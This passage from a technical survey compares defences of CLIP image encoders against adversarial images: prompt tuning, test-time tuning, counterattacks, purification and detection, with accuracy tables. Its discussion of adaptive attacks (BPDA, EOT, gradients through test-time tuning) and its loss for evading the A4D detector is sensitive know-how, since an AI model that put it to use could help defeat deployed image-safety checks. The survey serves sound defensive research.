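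In the cat example from the first section, the attack moves the photo's embedding from (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), which is closer to "dog" at (0.6, 0.8, 0) than to "cat" at (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose a new prompt moves the text embedding of "dog" to about (0.4, 0.917, 0). The attacked photo's embedding then has a dot product of 0.90 with "cat" and 0.88 with "dog", so CLIP classifies the photo correctly again. But CLIP would now misclassify a real dog photo with the same embedding as a cat. An attacker who can move the cat photo's embedding further, to (0.5, 0.8, 0.2), also succeeds again, because the dot products become 0.88 with "cat" and 0.93 with "dog".

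Prompt tuning therefore works best when the embeddings of attacked images are still separated by class and only the old boundary is misplaced. If an attacker can move any image's embedding almost anywhere, as with ordinary CLIP, no boundary will help for long. Li and colleagues confirm this in experiments where neither learned text prompts nor two other methods that train few parameters made ordinary CLIP much more robust.

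Adversarial prompt tuning does not protect systems that take only image features from CLIP, such as LLaVA. VEAttack's images would do the same damage to LLaVA with or without a tuned prompt for its CLIP encoder. The same is true of a search engine that compares images with images, or a generator that starts from an image embedding.

### APT and one learned word

Li and colleagues named their own method Adversarial Prompt Tuning, or APT. It differs from AdvPT in two ways. APT starts from an encoder trained with TeCoA, and it attacks the images afresh at every step, using the latest version of the prompt:

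$$\min_{V}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,V,\,y\big)$$

The researchers also tried computing all attacks with a fixed "a photo of a" prompt, so that they could reuse the attacked embeddings as AdvPT does, but fresh attacks were much more effective. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their tests, APT reached 23.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with 15.3% for AdvPT, although AdvPT had higher clean accuracy (58.8% compared with 54.9%).

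A single learned word, a vector of only 512 numbers, raised average clean accuracy over 11 datasets by 13 points and robust accuracy at 4/255 by 8.5 points. The learned words make little sense to people, and their nearest matches in CLIP's vocabulary include "wannabe" and "capsul".

The table shows results for longer prompts of 16 words, with ViT-B/32 and 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. Every method uses the same TeCoA encoder. "All" means the whole training set, except on ImageNet, where it means 100 images per class.

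| What training changes | Robust, 1 image per class | Robust, 16 per class | Robust, all | Clean, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (hand-written prompts) | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 33.0% |
| A pattern added to the image | 10.5% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 34.4% |
| A linear classification layer | 8.5% | 22.9% | 27.5% | 54.9% |
| APT, same words for all classes | 11.4% | 20.2% | 24.8% | 54.9% |
| APT, separate words for each class | 8.1% | 20.7% | 27.0% | 59.4% |

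With enough data, the linear layer is as robust as APT. This makes sense because both methods choose one vector per class and leave the image embeddings unchanged. APT still has higher clean accuracy, and it can handle new class names when all classes share the same learned words. The version with separate words for each class can't, because it has no learned words for classes that weren't in the training data.

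### Prompts inside the image encoder

Visual prompts can be pixel patterns or extra tokens that the transformer processes along with the patches. They change the image embedding itself, so they could in principle make it harder for an attack to change. But in Li and colleagues' tests, the pixel pattern added at most 2.8 points of robustness at 4/255 and 6.9 points at 1/255. In the TeCoA experiments, visual prompts were less effective than fine-tuning the whole encoder when training used text.

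Later methods put learned tokens into several layers of both encoders. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2024) introduced FAP, which trains such prompts on a few images per class. Its loss makes image and text features more consistent with each other and encourages the image features of attacked and unaltered photos to stay distinguishable. The paper reports that FAP matched the best zero-shot robustness at the time with 1% of the training data, which on ImageNet would be about 13 photos per class.

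Keeping attacked and unaltered features distinguishable is the opposite of FARE's aim, which is to make them identical. One possible reason for the difference is that a few tokens cannot undo an attack on a frozen encoder, so prompt tuning works better if the model can recognise attacked images and handle them differently.

*Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines prompt tuning with distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as an extension of FAP. A teacher's probabilities can help when there are few training images because, unlike one-hot labels, they show how similar the classes are.

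Visual prompts could protect a vision-language model if its developer added them to the model's encoder. But they would also change the patch tokens, and a loss based on class names, like TeCoA's, would do nothing to keep those tokens close to the ones the language model was trained on.

### Overfitting to the training classes

A prompt tuned on some classes can make CLIP less robust on others. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, tracked this during training on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. The loss on attacked images stayed stable for the training classes but kept rising for unseen classes. The gap between attacked and unaltered images also grew only for the unseen classes, so the prompt was losing robustness as well as general accuracy on them.

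The researchers then divided the classes of 11 datasets into two groups, trained on 16 images per class from one group, and tested on both. The table gives averages for ViT-B/32 at 4/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under 100-step PGD in every column but the last, which also leaves out ImageNet. ADAPT is the researchers' own method.

| Prompts | Seen, clean | Seen, robust | Unseen, clean | Unseen, robust | Unseen, AutoAttack |
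|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no tuning | 44.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% | 16.1% | 13.2% |
| APT (text) | 58.6% | 27.4% | 30.1% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| ADAPT (text) | 60.0% | 27.5% | 39.0% | 15.7% | 12.6% |
| FAP (text and image) | 58.0% | 28.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% | 12.2% |
| ADAPT (text and image) | 56.8% | 28.5% | 41.4% | 17.8% | 13.8% |

APT nearly doubles robust accuracy on the seen classes but loses about a third of it on the unseen ones. The worst case is EuroSAT, the satellite images, where APT raises robust accuracy on seen classes from 23.5% to 54.8% and lowers it on unseen classes from 22.4% to 5.3%. (The text-only methods here almost certainly start from a robust encoder like TeCoA's, given how little text prompts do for ordinary CLIP.)

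Overfitting depends on the training data. When Li and colleagues trained a single prompt word on 100 photos from each ImageNet class, average robust accuracy on ten other datasets rose from 10.4% to 12.1%. One word shared by 1,000 varied classes probably can't store much detail about any of them. Much of the gain came from the pet dataset, whose breeds overlap with ImageNet's.

### Consistency with the original CLIP

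Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, try to limit overfitting by tying the tuned model to a frozen copy of CLIP. Their method, CAPT, learns 16 tokens in each of the first nine layers of both encoders, about 184,000 numbers in total. With x for an image and x′ for its attacked version, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,y)+\lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x')\,\|\,P(x)\big)+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x')\,\|\,P_0(x)\big)\Big]$$

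P denotes the tuned model's class probabilities, and P<sub>0</sub> denotes those of the frozen CLIP. The loss trains the tuned model to classify unaltered images correctly and pulls its predictions for attacked images towards two targets. The frozen CLIP receives only the unaltered image, unlike in PMG-AFT.

The weight α is supposed to reflect how reliable the frozen CLIP is, but the published formula does the reverse. It works out as

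$$\alpha=\frac{p}{p+p_0}$$

where p and p<sub>0</sub> are the probabilities that the tuned and frozen models give the correct class. If the tuned model gives it 80% and the frozen CLIP only 20%, the frozen CLIP gets 80% of the weight. This may be a misprint, or it may deliberately or accidentally act as a brake that grows stronger as the tuned model moves ahead of the original.

CAPT also starts from TeCoA's weights. The table compares it with APT after training on 16 images per class.

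| Dataset and budget | APT, clean | APT, robust | CAPT, clean | CAPT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 58.0% | 40.8% | 64.3% | 38.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.8% | 12.2% | 61.0% | 21.7% |
| Pets, 1/255 | 83.1% | 65.6% | 84.9% | 61.2% |
| Pets, 4/255 | 67.8% | 20.3% | 80.0% | 40.9% |

CAPT is less robust than APT at 1/255 but better by a surprisingly large margin at 4/255. FAP also has prompts in both encoders, yet it reached only 43.3% clean and 13.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet's seen classes in Chen and colleagues' tests.

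The frozen CLIP accounts for only a small part of CAPT's lead. Without it, CAPT's robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 is already 18.5%. Adding it raises robust accuracy by 3.3 points on ImageNet, 3.0 points on a newer set of ImageNet photos and 0.4 points on sketches of the same classes. Yang and colleagues report that CAPT trained on ImageNet was the most robust method on nine of ten datasets with other classes, all except EuroSAT.

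### A mixture of prompts

Zhao and colleagues introduced MoAPT, also called AMPT, which learns several short text prompts instead of one long one. In a preliminary test on five datasets, four prompts of 16 vectors each were 4.3 points more robust than a single prompt of 64, with the same number of trained values. They suggest that a long prompt is harder to optimise.

MoAPT usually learns eight prompts. A small two-layer network, the router, uses the image embedding to decide how much each prompt should count. The text embedding of class k then depends on the image:

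$$t_k(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{8} w_m\big(f(x)\big)\,g(V_m,c_k)$$

The weights w<sub>m</sub> add up to 1. If they were the same for every image, the sum would be one fixed vector per class, as with a single prompt. Only the router lets the boundary vary from image to image, but it improves robust accuracy less than the extra prompts do. On Caltech101, using several prompts instead of one raised robust accuracy from 56.8% to 59.2%, and adding the router raised it to 60.1%. The attacker in these tests also had access to the router. *TAME* (2026) also uses a mixture, but adapts the prompts at test time.

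Starting from TeCoA's weights and training on all the data, MoAPT reached 25.9% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 over 11 datasets, compared with 23.7% for APT. Under AutoAttack, MoAPT reached 21.2% and APT 19.6%. With 16 training images per class, MoAPT's lead shrank to less than a percentage point under either attack.

MoAPT reduces overfitting but is far from solving it. Zhao and colleagues trained prompts on Caltech101 and tested them on nine other datasets. MoAPT reached 18.4% clean and 4.9% robust accuracy, compared with 14.8% and 3.4% for APT. Both did worse than hand-written prompts, which need no tuning. The comparison leaves these out, but results elsewhere in the paper give them averages of 27.4% and 6.7% on the same nine datasets.

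### Decoy prompts

Chen and colleagues blame overfitting on shortcuts, meaning patterns that identify attacked images of the training classes but are useless for other classes. ADAPT trains extra prompts, called decoys, to pick up these shortcuts, and keeps the main prompt away from them. Each training step works as follows:

1. Attack a batch of images using the main prompt.
2. Choose one decoy at random from a small pool. Update it to classify the attacked images correctly while making its text embeddings less similar to those of the hand-written prompt.
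3. Update the main prompt to classify the same images correctly, while staying close to the hand-written prompt and at right angles to the decoy.

The main prompt's loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x',y)+\beta\,\|t-t_H\|_1+\lambda\cos^2\!\big(\bar t,\ \mathrm{sg}(\bar t_d)\big)$$

Here t and t<sub>H</sub> are the text embeddings from the main and hand-written prompts, t̄ and t̄<sub>d</sub> are the average embeddings over all classes for the main prompt and the decoy, and sg is the stop-gradient from Sim-CLIP. Testing uses only the main prompt, so the decoys add no computation at that stage.

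With text prompts alone, ADAPT raises robust accuracy on unseen classes from 11.0% with APT to 15.7%, with no loss on seen classes. About half of that gain comes from the decoys, which affect the main prompt only through the last term of the loss. Removing that term lowers robust accuracy on unseen classes to 13.2%. The other half comes from staying close to the hand-written prompt. Without that restriction, ADAPT reaches 12.5%, so the two parts work better together.

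The paper also proves that ADAPT's prompts do not rely on shortcuts on unseen classes if they stay close enough to the hand-written prompts and depend little enough on shortcut directions. But the proof assumes that the hand-written prompts do not depend on those directions at all. Under that assumption, the hand-written prompts meet both conditions perfectly, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a learned prompt on unseen classes.

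On unseen classes, the text version of ADAPT is slightly less accurate than TeCoA without prompt tuning, with or without an attack. The version with prompts in both encoders is 1.6 points more robust than TeCoA under PGD, but only 0.6 points more robust under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower. FAP is very slightly more robust than TeCoA under PGD but one point less robust under AutoAttack.

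A user with a fixed list of classes and some labelled photos can add a tuned text prompt to a robust encoder with little compute. If the list changes, the user can go back to "a photo of a" without losing anything, because tuning the prompt leaves the encoder unchanged. Visual prompts are just as easy to remove, but image embeddings computed with and without them are not interchangeable, so a search service would have to store both.

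## Defences applied at test time

A prompt learned in advance tends to favour the classes in its training data. Test-time defences avoid this by acting only when an image arrives. Some tune a prompt for that one image, while others alter the image or flag it as suspicious. They leave the encoder's weights unchanged, and the best raise CLIP's accuracy under attack from almost zero to about 50%.

Most of these scores, however, come from tests in which the attacker ignores the defence. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, could do much more damage. The purification study described below includes an attacker who knows about the defence, but its result is hard to interpret.

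### Tuning a prompt for each image

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, introduced test-time adversarial prompt tuning, which they presented at the CVPR conference in 2025. TAPT starts with prompts that have already had adversarial training on ImageNet. For each new image, it works as follows:

1. Make 63 randomly cropped and flipped copies and classify them along with the original.
2. Keep the most confident 10% of these views, about six.
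3. Measure how uncertain their average prediction is, and how far their features are from those of typical ImageNet photos.
4. Change the prompts by one gradient step to reduce both.
5. Classify the image with the new prompts, then reset them.

The loss for the fourth step is

$$L = H(\bar p)+\alpha L_{\mathrm{adv}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{clean}}$$

Here p̄ is the average of the selected views' class probabilities. H is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability. The other two terms compare the mean and variance of the image features in each layer with stored values from ImageNet. One set of stored values was computed with adversarially trained prompts and the other with ordinary ones, and the two sets are weighted equally.

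Tuning adds 0.095 seconds per image when only the image encoder has prompts, and about 0.165 seconds when both encoders do. When TAPT kept adapting its prompts without resetting them, its accuracy on attacked ImageNet photos fell from 49.9% to 0.5%.

*R-TPT* (2025) introduces a simpler method that tunes only a text prompt of four vectors, starting from "a photo of a". It takes one tuning step per image and needs no stored ImageNet features. It creates its views of the image with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of a photo.

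R-TPT also changes the entropy term, penalising only the uncertainty within each view, whereas TAPT also penalises disagreement between views. Suppose one view gives "cat" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, with "dog" as the only other class. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.693, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.325. The remaining 0.368 comes from disagreement between the views. According to *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the terms that R-TPT drops create conflicts under attack. A likely reason is that forcing the views to agree can shift the predictions of unaffected views towards the wrong answer. R-TPT then combines the views' predictions, giving the most weight to the most reliable ones.

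*TAME*, from the team behind TAPT, uses five sets of prompts, which a small router mixes differently for each image. Two extra loss terms keep the router from relying on one set and keep the sets from becoming too similar. It uses 256 views per image and adds 0.105 to 0.172 seconds. That is hardly more than TAPT adds, but TAME ran on a newer GPU.

### Robust and clean accuracy

The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets for ViT-B/16 at 1/255, as reported in *TAME*. APT is the version with separate prompts in both encoders, tuned in advance on ImageNet.

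| Method | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with hand-written prompts | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| APT | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| R-TPT | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| TAPT | 48.1% | 53.8% |
| TAME | 51.6% | 54.1% |

These defences largely preserve accuracy on clean images. TAME averages 63.4% on unaltered images, compared with 63.0% for the same prompts without test-time tuning. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), R-TPT raised CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 68.1% to 71.2%, probably because it combines several views of each image.

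Most of TAME's robustness comes from matching the stored features. On ImageNet, its accuracy under attack was 25.3% with neither the entropy loss nor feature matching, 30.5% with the entropy loss alone, 57.6% with feature matching alone and 61.7% with both. R-TPT reached 54.8% on ImageNet without feature matching, so combining many views may account for much of its robustness.

Larger perturbations are still a problem for TAME. With one tuning step, its average accuracy under PGD falls from 51.6% at 1/255 to 18.3% at 4/255. Four steps raise accuracy at 4/255 to 28.8% but require more computation.

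All three test-time methods in the table score higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the same happens with ViT-B/32. This is a warning sign, because AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack and does lower APT's score. The result makes sense if the attacks were computed without the test-time defence, since an attack that is stronger against one model need not be stronger against another. *TAME* describes such an attacker, who has CLIP's weights and alters the image before the defence runs.

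Comparisons between test-time defences and fine-tuned encoders can be unfair, because an attack on a fine-tuned encoder targets the whole defence, while an attack on CLIP alone ignores any tuning done at test time. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) compares the fine-tuned encoder FARE with A-TPT, a newer prompt-tuning method, on eight datasets. Both kept 40.3% accuracy under attack, but A-TPT had 58.6% clean accuracy and FARE had 42.2%. FARE therefore lost only 1.9 points under attack, far less than in other studies, so the attack may have been weak or computed on a different encoder.

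### How a defence can hide useful gradients

Some defences make PGD's gradients useless without removing the images that would fool the model, so they look stronger than they are.

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero. An attacker can keep the real compression when running the model but use a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

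Randomness creates a different problem. If a defence crops the image at random, a gradient computed for one crop may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker can average over many random draws r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>m</sub> of the defence, a technique called EOT (expectation over transformation):

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(r(x)))\big]\ \approx\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(r_i(x))\big)$$

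Random effects that differ between draws largely cancel out, which leaves a direction that works for most of them.

An optimisation loop, such as TAPT's tuning step, hides gradients in another way. The tuned prompt P depends on the image, so each pixel affects the loss both directly and through the prompt:

$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}+\left(\frac{\partial P}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial P}$$

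An ordinary attack on CLIP computes only the first term, using the untuned prompt. An attacker who knew about TAPT could compute both terms, because TAPT takes only one tuning step. A 100-step attack would have to run TAPT 100 times, which would take about 17 seconds per image plus time for the gradients. The attacker would also have to average over TAPT's random crops. *TAME* reports no attack of this kind on TAME, TAPT or R-TPT, so its figures of around 50% apply only to attackers who ignore the tuning.

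Adaptive attacks have broken similar defences for ordinary image classifiers. *DRIFT* (2025) combined BPDA and EOT to attack defences on four classifiers. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell to 0% on all four. BaRT, which applies random transformations, kept between 5% and 11% under PGD, compared with a clean accuracy of between 51% and 74%. The paper's own defence, also called DRIFT, kept at least 51%. The attack needed too much memory to run on DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, so DiffPure was not tested against it.

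### Test-time counterattack

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, defend CLIP by attacking the image a second time. They observed that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image unusually little. They call this false stability, and measure it with the ratio

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|_2}{\|f(x)\|_2}$$

where n is random noise. If an image's embedding has a length of 10 and noise moves it by 1, τ is 0.1.

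Their method, TTC, adds noise of up to 4/255 and computes τ. If τ is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies it with only the noise added. Otherwise, it uses PGD to push the embedding as far as possible from its current position:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2$$

TTC defends images with nearly the same objective that FARE uses to attack its training images, on the assumption that the current embedding is wrong and that moving away from it will help. TTC normally takes two steps and averages the perturbations, with weights of about 2% for the noise, 12% for the first step and 87% for the second.

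The next table gives averages over 16 datasets under ten-step PGD. Averaging views means combining CLIP's predictions for nine flipped and cropped versions of the image, with no counterattack. TTC used five steps against the larger attack.

| Method | Clean, setting for 1/255 | Robust, 1/255 | Clean, setting for 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 0.1% |
| Averaging views | 61.8% | 33.3% | 61.8% | 7.8% |
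| TTC | 59.8% | 39.2% | 56.0% | 20.6% |

Averaging a few views gives most of TTC's robustness at 1/255 without lowering clean accuracy, although the scores from averaging vary more between runs. Cropping and flipping are therefore enough to disrupt many of these attacks.

TTC's average clean accuracy also does not show its large loss on ImageNet, from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. The best number of steps depends on the size of the attack, which a real defender usually does not know in advance. Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps when the size is unknown, so the 20.6% at 4/255 depends on knowing it.

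TTC also works with fine-tuned encoders. At 1/255, it raised FARE's robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9% and TeCoA's from 26.5% to 29.1%. Fine-tuning makes an encoder less sensitive to pixel changes, which probably makes the counterattack less effective.

In all these tests, the attacker had the encoder's weights but did not know about TTC. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks have got around earlier test-time defences, citing a 2022 study by Francesco Croce and colleagues. They also describe an adaptive attack on TTC that approximates the counterattack with a single step and runs PGD through it. They say it may break the defence but report no score. An attacker might also be able to raise τ above 0.2. TTC would then add only random noise, which on its own left CLIP with 3.9% accuracy at 1/255.

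Even an ordinary attack can weaken TTC if it uses more steps. *TTP* (2025), which introduces a rival defence, reports that TTC's average accuracy was only 6.8% under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. That test used a different set of datasets, so the number of steps may not explain the whole drop from 20.6%. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that under strong attacks the counterattack can move an image towards the wrong text, which may be one cause of the drop. The counterattack's results also change when the image is flipped or slightly noisy. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) tries to improve the counterattack with several views of each image.

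### Purification with a generative model

Purification rebuilds an image before encoding and aims to remove the perturbation while keeping the content. Akbarian and colleagues tested this against the targeted attacks on ImageBind. Their best version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it with some randomness. The VAE produces ten reconstructions, the downstream system processes each one, and a majority vote decides the label.

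The table shows how a classifier labelled pictures that an image generator made from the resulting embeddings.

| Defence | Attacked, attacker's label | Attacked, correct label | Not attacked, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 42% |
| One VAE reconstruction | 0% | 22% | 43% |
| Ten VAE reconstructions | 0% | 43% | 46% |
| Ten diffusion reconstructions | 0% | 34% | 45% |

One reconstruction stops the attacker from getting the chosen label, but the vote matters for recovering the correct label. With ten VAE reconstructions, the attacker's label was among the classifier's top five for 2% of pictures, compared with 90% without a defence.

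The VAE adds about 0.3 seconds, which the researchers compare with 18.3 seconds for the rest of the system. That comparison seems to leave out the extra encoder and image generator runs that the vote requires. For a simple classifier, 0.3 seconds would be a large delay. But unlike a tuned text prompt, purification changes the image itself, so it can also be placed in front of a model such as LLaVA.

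The attack images in the table were computed without the VAE. In a separate test, the attacker knew about the VAE and ran PGD through it for up to 3,000 steps. An attack succeeded if the embedding reached a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the target text. Most attacks succeeded in fewer than 1,000 steps without the VAE, but none succeeded with it, and most of those stayed below a similarity of 0.19.

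This is better evidence than a test with an unaware attacker, but it is not conclusive. Akbarian and colleagues attribute the attack's failure partly to the VAE disrupting the flow of gradients, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. They do not describe averaging gradients over many random reconstructions, replacing the VAE with a smoother approximation or using an attack that needs no gradients. Such steps can matter a great deal. JPEG compression stopped most illusions on the same encoder until Zhang and colleagues included an approximation of it in their attack. Akbarian and colleagues also note that MagNet, a 2017 defence that cleaned images with autoencoders, remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

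Xu and Sun describe CLIPure, a 2025 method that purifies the embedding instead of the pixels. One version uses a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings to estimate how likely an embedding is to belong to a clean image, then adjusts the embedding to raise that likelihood. This avoids rebuilding the image, but purifying the summary embedding would not repair the patch tokens that LLaVA uses.

### Detecting attacked images

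A detector flags suspicious images so that a system can reject them or send them to a person, rather than trying to recover the right answer. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) introduced A4D, which uses CLIP to detect attacks on other image classifiers.

A4D compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of ten sentences, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It rescales the ten similarities using 200 clean images, then combines them into one score with weights that capture the main way the clean images vary. This takes about 0.009 seconds per image.

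The researchers measure success by AUC, the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. Across four classifiers, AUC was between 95% and 99.7% for PGD at 8/255, but only 63% to 86% for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, two attacks designed to find very small changes. The perturbations from these two attacks follow the edges of objects more closely and look less like noise.

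The choice of sentences also matters. "A noisy image" was almost useless, although it means much the same as some sentences that worked. Krakover and colleagues chose the sentences by their performance on validation data, so results on new kinds of attack could be worse.

None of the attackers knew about A4D, and none attacked CLIP itself. An attacker who targets CLIP's embedding could probably control the detector's score at the same time. With s for that score, y for the target text and λ for a weight, the attacker could minimise

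$$1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(y)\big)+\lambda\,s(x+\delta)$$

The second term keeps the image from looking suspicious. It restricts the embedding in only one of hundreds of directions, which leaves plenty of room to approach the target. The A4D study reports no result for this attack. But the detector that Zhang and colleagues tried on ImageBind had trouble with illusions designed only to survive JPEG compression, so illusions designed to evade detection would probably be even harder to catch.

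## What robustness costs in zero-shot accuracy

Test-time defences keep most of CLIP's clean accuracy, but almost none have been tested against an attacker who knows about them. The evidence for fine-tuned encoders is much stronger, but they lose more accuracy. On 13 datasets outside its training data, the version of FARE trained at 4/255 classifies 61.1% of unaltered images correctly, 12 percentage points less than the original CLIP. Part of that loss may come from short training on ImageNet rather than from robustness.

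### Accuracy on 13 datasets

The most useful figures are still from Schlarmann and colleagues' 2024 paper, because they tested every encoder the same way. All the encoders are ViT-L/14, and the attacks are the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. The first row is ImageNet, which the TeCoA and FARE encoders were trained on, and the next eight rows are a selection from the 13 other datasets. The averages cover all 13 but not ImageNet.

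| Dataset | CLIP | TeCoA² | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 80.2% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 70.4% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 83.3% | 80.7% | 84.8% | 78.4% | 84.7% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 99.3% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 93.4% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny images) | 95.2% | 87.5% | 89.5% | 79.6% | 77.7% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 50.1% | 70.5% | 37.9% | 63.8% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 51.8% | 70.6% | 38.4% | 58.1% |
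| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6% | 26.1% | 25.4% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6% | 58.4% | 59.7% | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| PCAM (tissue images) | 52.0% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| **Average, clean** | 73.1% | 60.0% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 61.1% |
| **Average, 2/255** | 0% | 43.6% | 43.1% | 42.3% | 45.9% |
| **Average, 4/255** | 0% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 31.9% | 32.4% |

The loss in accuracy varies widely across datasets. TeCoA⁴ loses about half of CLIP's accuracy on car models and flowers, but only 6 points on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as "ship" and "cat". Telling two car models apart depends on fine detail, and an encoder that ignores small pixel changes may also ignore some of that detail. TeCoA² gains 5 points on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet's class names.

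EuroSAT has a large influence on the averages. Without it, FARE² would trail CLIP by 3.3 points rather than 6.1. The dataset has ten classes, so FARE⁴'s 18.3% accuracy on it is not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

Raising FARE's training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 5.9 points. It raises robust accuracy by 11.9 points at 4/255 but by only 2.8 points at 2/255, so the larger budget is a poor choice for anyone who expects only small attacks. The training loss also matters, since FARE⁴ beats TeCoA² on all three averages.

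Robustness is lowest on many of the same fine-grained tasks. Under attacks at 4/255, FARE⁴ keeps 74.4% accuracy on STL-10 but only 12.7% on car models and 2.6% on aircraft models.

### A robust score that is only chance

In PCAM, the model must decide whether a tissue image contains a tumour, so guessing gives about 50%. Ordinary CLIP scores 52.0%, barely better than guessing. FARE⁴ scores 50.0% on unaltered images and 50.2% under attack at both budgets. It probably gives nearly every image the same answer, and an attack cannot easily change an answer that does not depend on the image. TeCoA⁴ falls from 50.0% to 44.0% under attack at 4/255.

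Those 6 points on PCAM account for most of FARE⁴'s lead over TeCoA⁴ at 4/255. FARE⁴ leads by 0.5 points on average over all 13 datasets, but without PCAM it averages 30.98% and TeCoA⁴ averages 30.92%. The attacks used 1,000 images per dataset, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the test doesn't show that either encoder is more robust at this budget.

FARE⁴'s lead at 2/255 is 3.6 points with PCAM and 3.7 without it, so it does not depend on that dataset. PCAM did account for FARE's lead over QT-AFT in the tests by Waseda and colleagues, so an average that includes it needs checking.

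### Why results from different studies cannot be ranked together

TeCoA's results show why comparing accuracy across studies can be misleading. In the PMG-AFT study, TeCoA had 47.0% clean accuracy and 27.0% robust accuracy at 1/255. In the table above, TeCoA⁴ has 54.2% clean accuracy and 31.9% robust accuracy at 4/255. Both studies used the same loss function, but the first fine-tuned a small ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet at 1/255, and the second fine-tuned a ViT-L/14 on the full ImageNet at 4/255. They also used different test datasets and attacks.

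FARE's clean loss varies just as much. These figures, all from Schlarmann and colleagues, use the same 13 datasets:

| Encoder | Training budget | CLIP, clean | FARE, clean | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 64.1% | 60.5% | 3.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | 64.1% | 48.6% | 15.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2/255 | 73.1% | 67.0% | 6.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | 73.1% | 61.1% | 12.0 |

A method tested only at 1/255 can appear to lose almost no zero-shot accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* tested FARE at that budget with ViT-B/32 on 14 datasets and reported a loss of only 2.6 points. A new method that loses 5 points at 4/255 would be a much bigger achievement than one that loses 3 points at 1/255.

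Including ImageNet in the average also affects how methods compare. Dong and colleagues include it, while Schlarmann and colleagues report it separately. With ViT-B/32 trained and attacked at 1/255, TeCoA leads FARE by 0.2 points on the 13 other datasets. Including ImageNet would raise the lead to 1.6 points, because TeCoA's training uses ImageNet's labels.

Some methods also train on the classes they are tested on. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 68.9% accuracy on pet photos under AutoAttack at 4/255, well above FARE⁴'s 50.7%. But that model was trained on 16 images per class, while FARE⁴ was trained without labelled pet photos. The paper's zero-shot tests use a different combination, with training at 1/255 and attacks at 4/255.

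Smaller details of the attack also change the scores:

- **Numerical precision.** Waseda and colleagues found that attacks computed with 32-bit numbers were significantly stronger than those computed with 16-bit numbers. They used 32-bit numbers throughout, unlike Schlarmann and colleagues.
- **Loss function.** Schlarmann and colleagues used a targeted version of one APGD loss, which is stronger than the untargeted version that Mao and colleagues used for TeCoA.
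- **Image size.** Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CIFAR images at their original 32 × 32 pixels. The attacker could then change 3,072 values, compared with 150,528 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

A comparison is fair only if one study runs all the methods with the same encoder, training data, budget, datasets and attack. Even then, the baselines need suitable training settings, as the retraining of TeCoA showed.

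### Explanations for the loss

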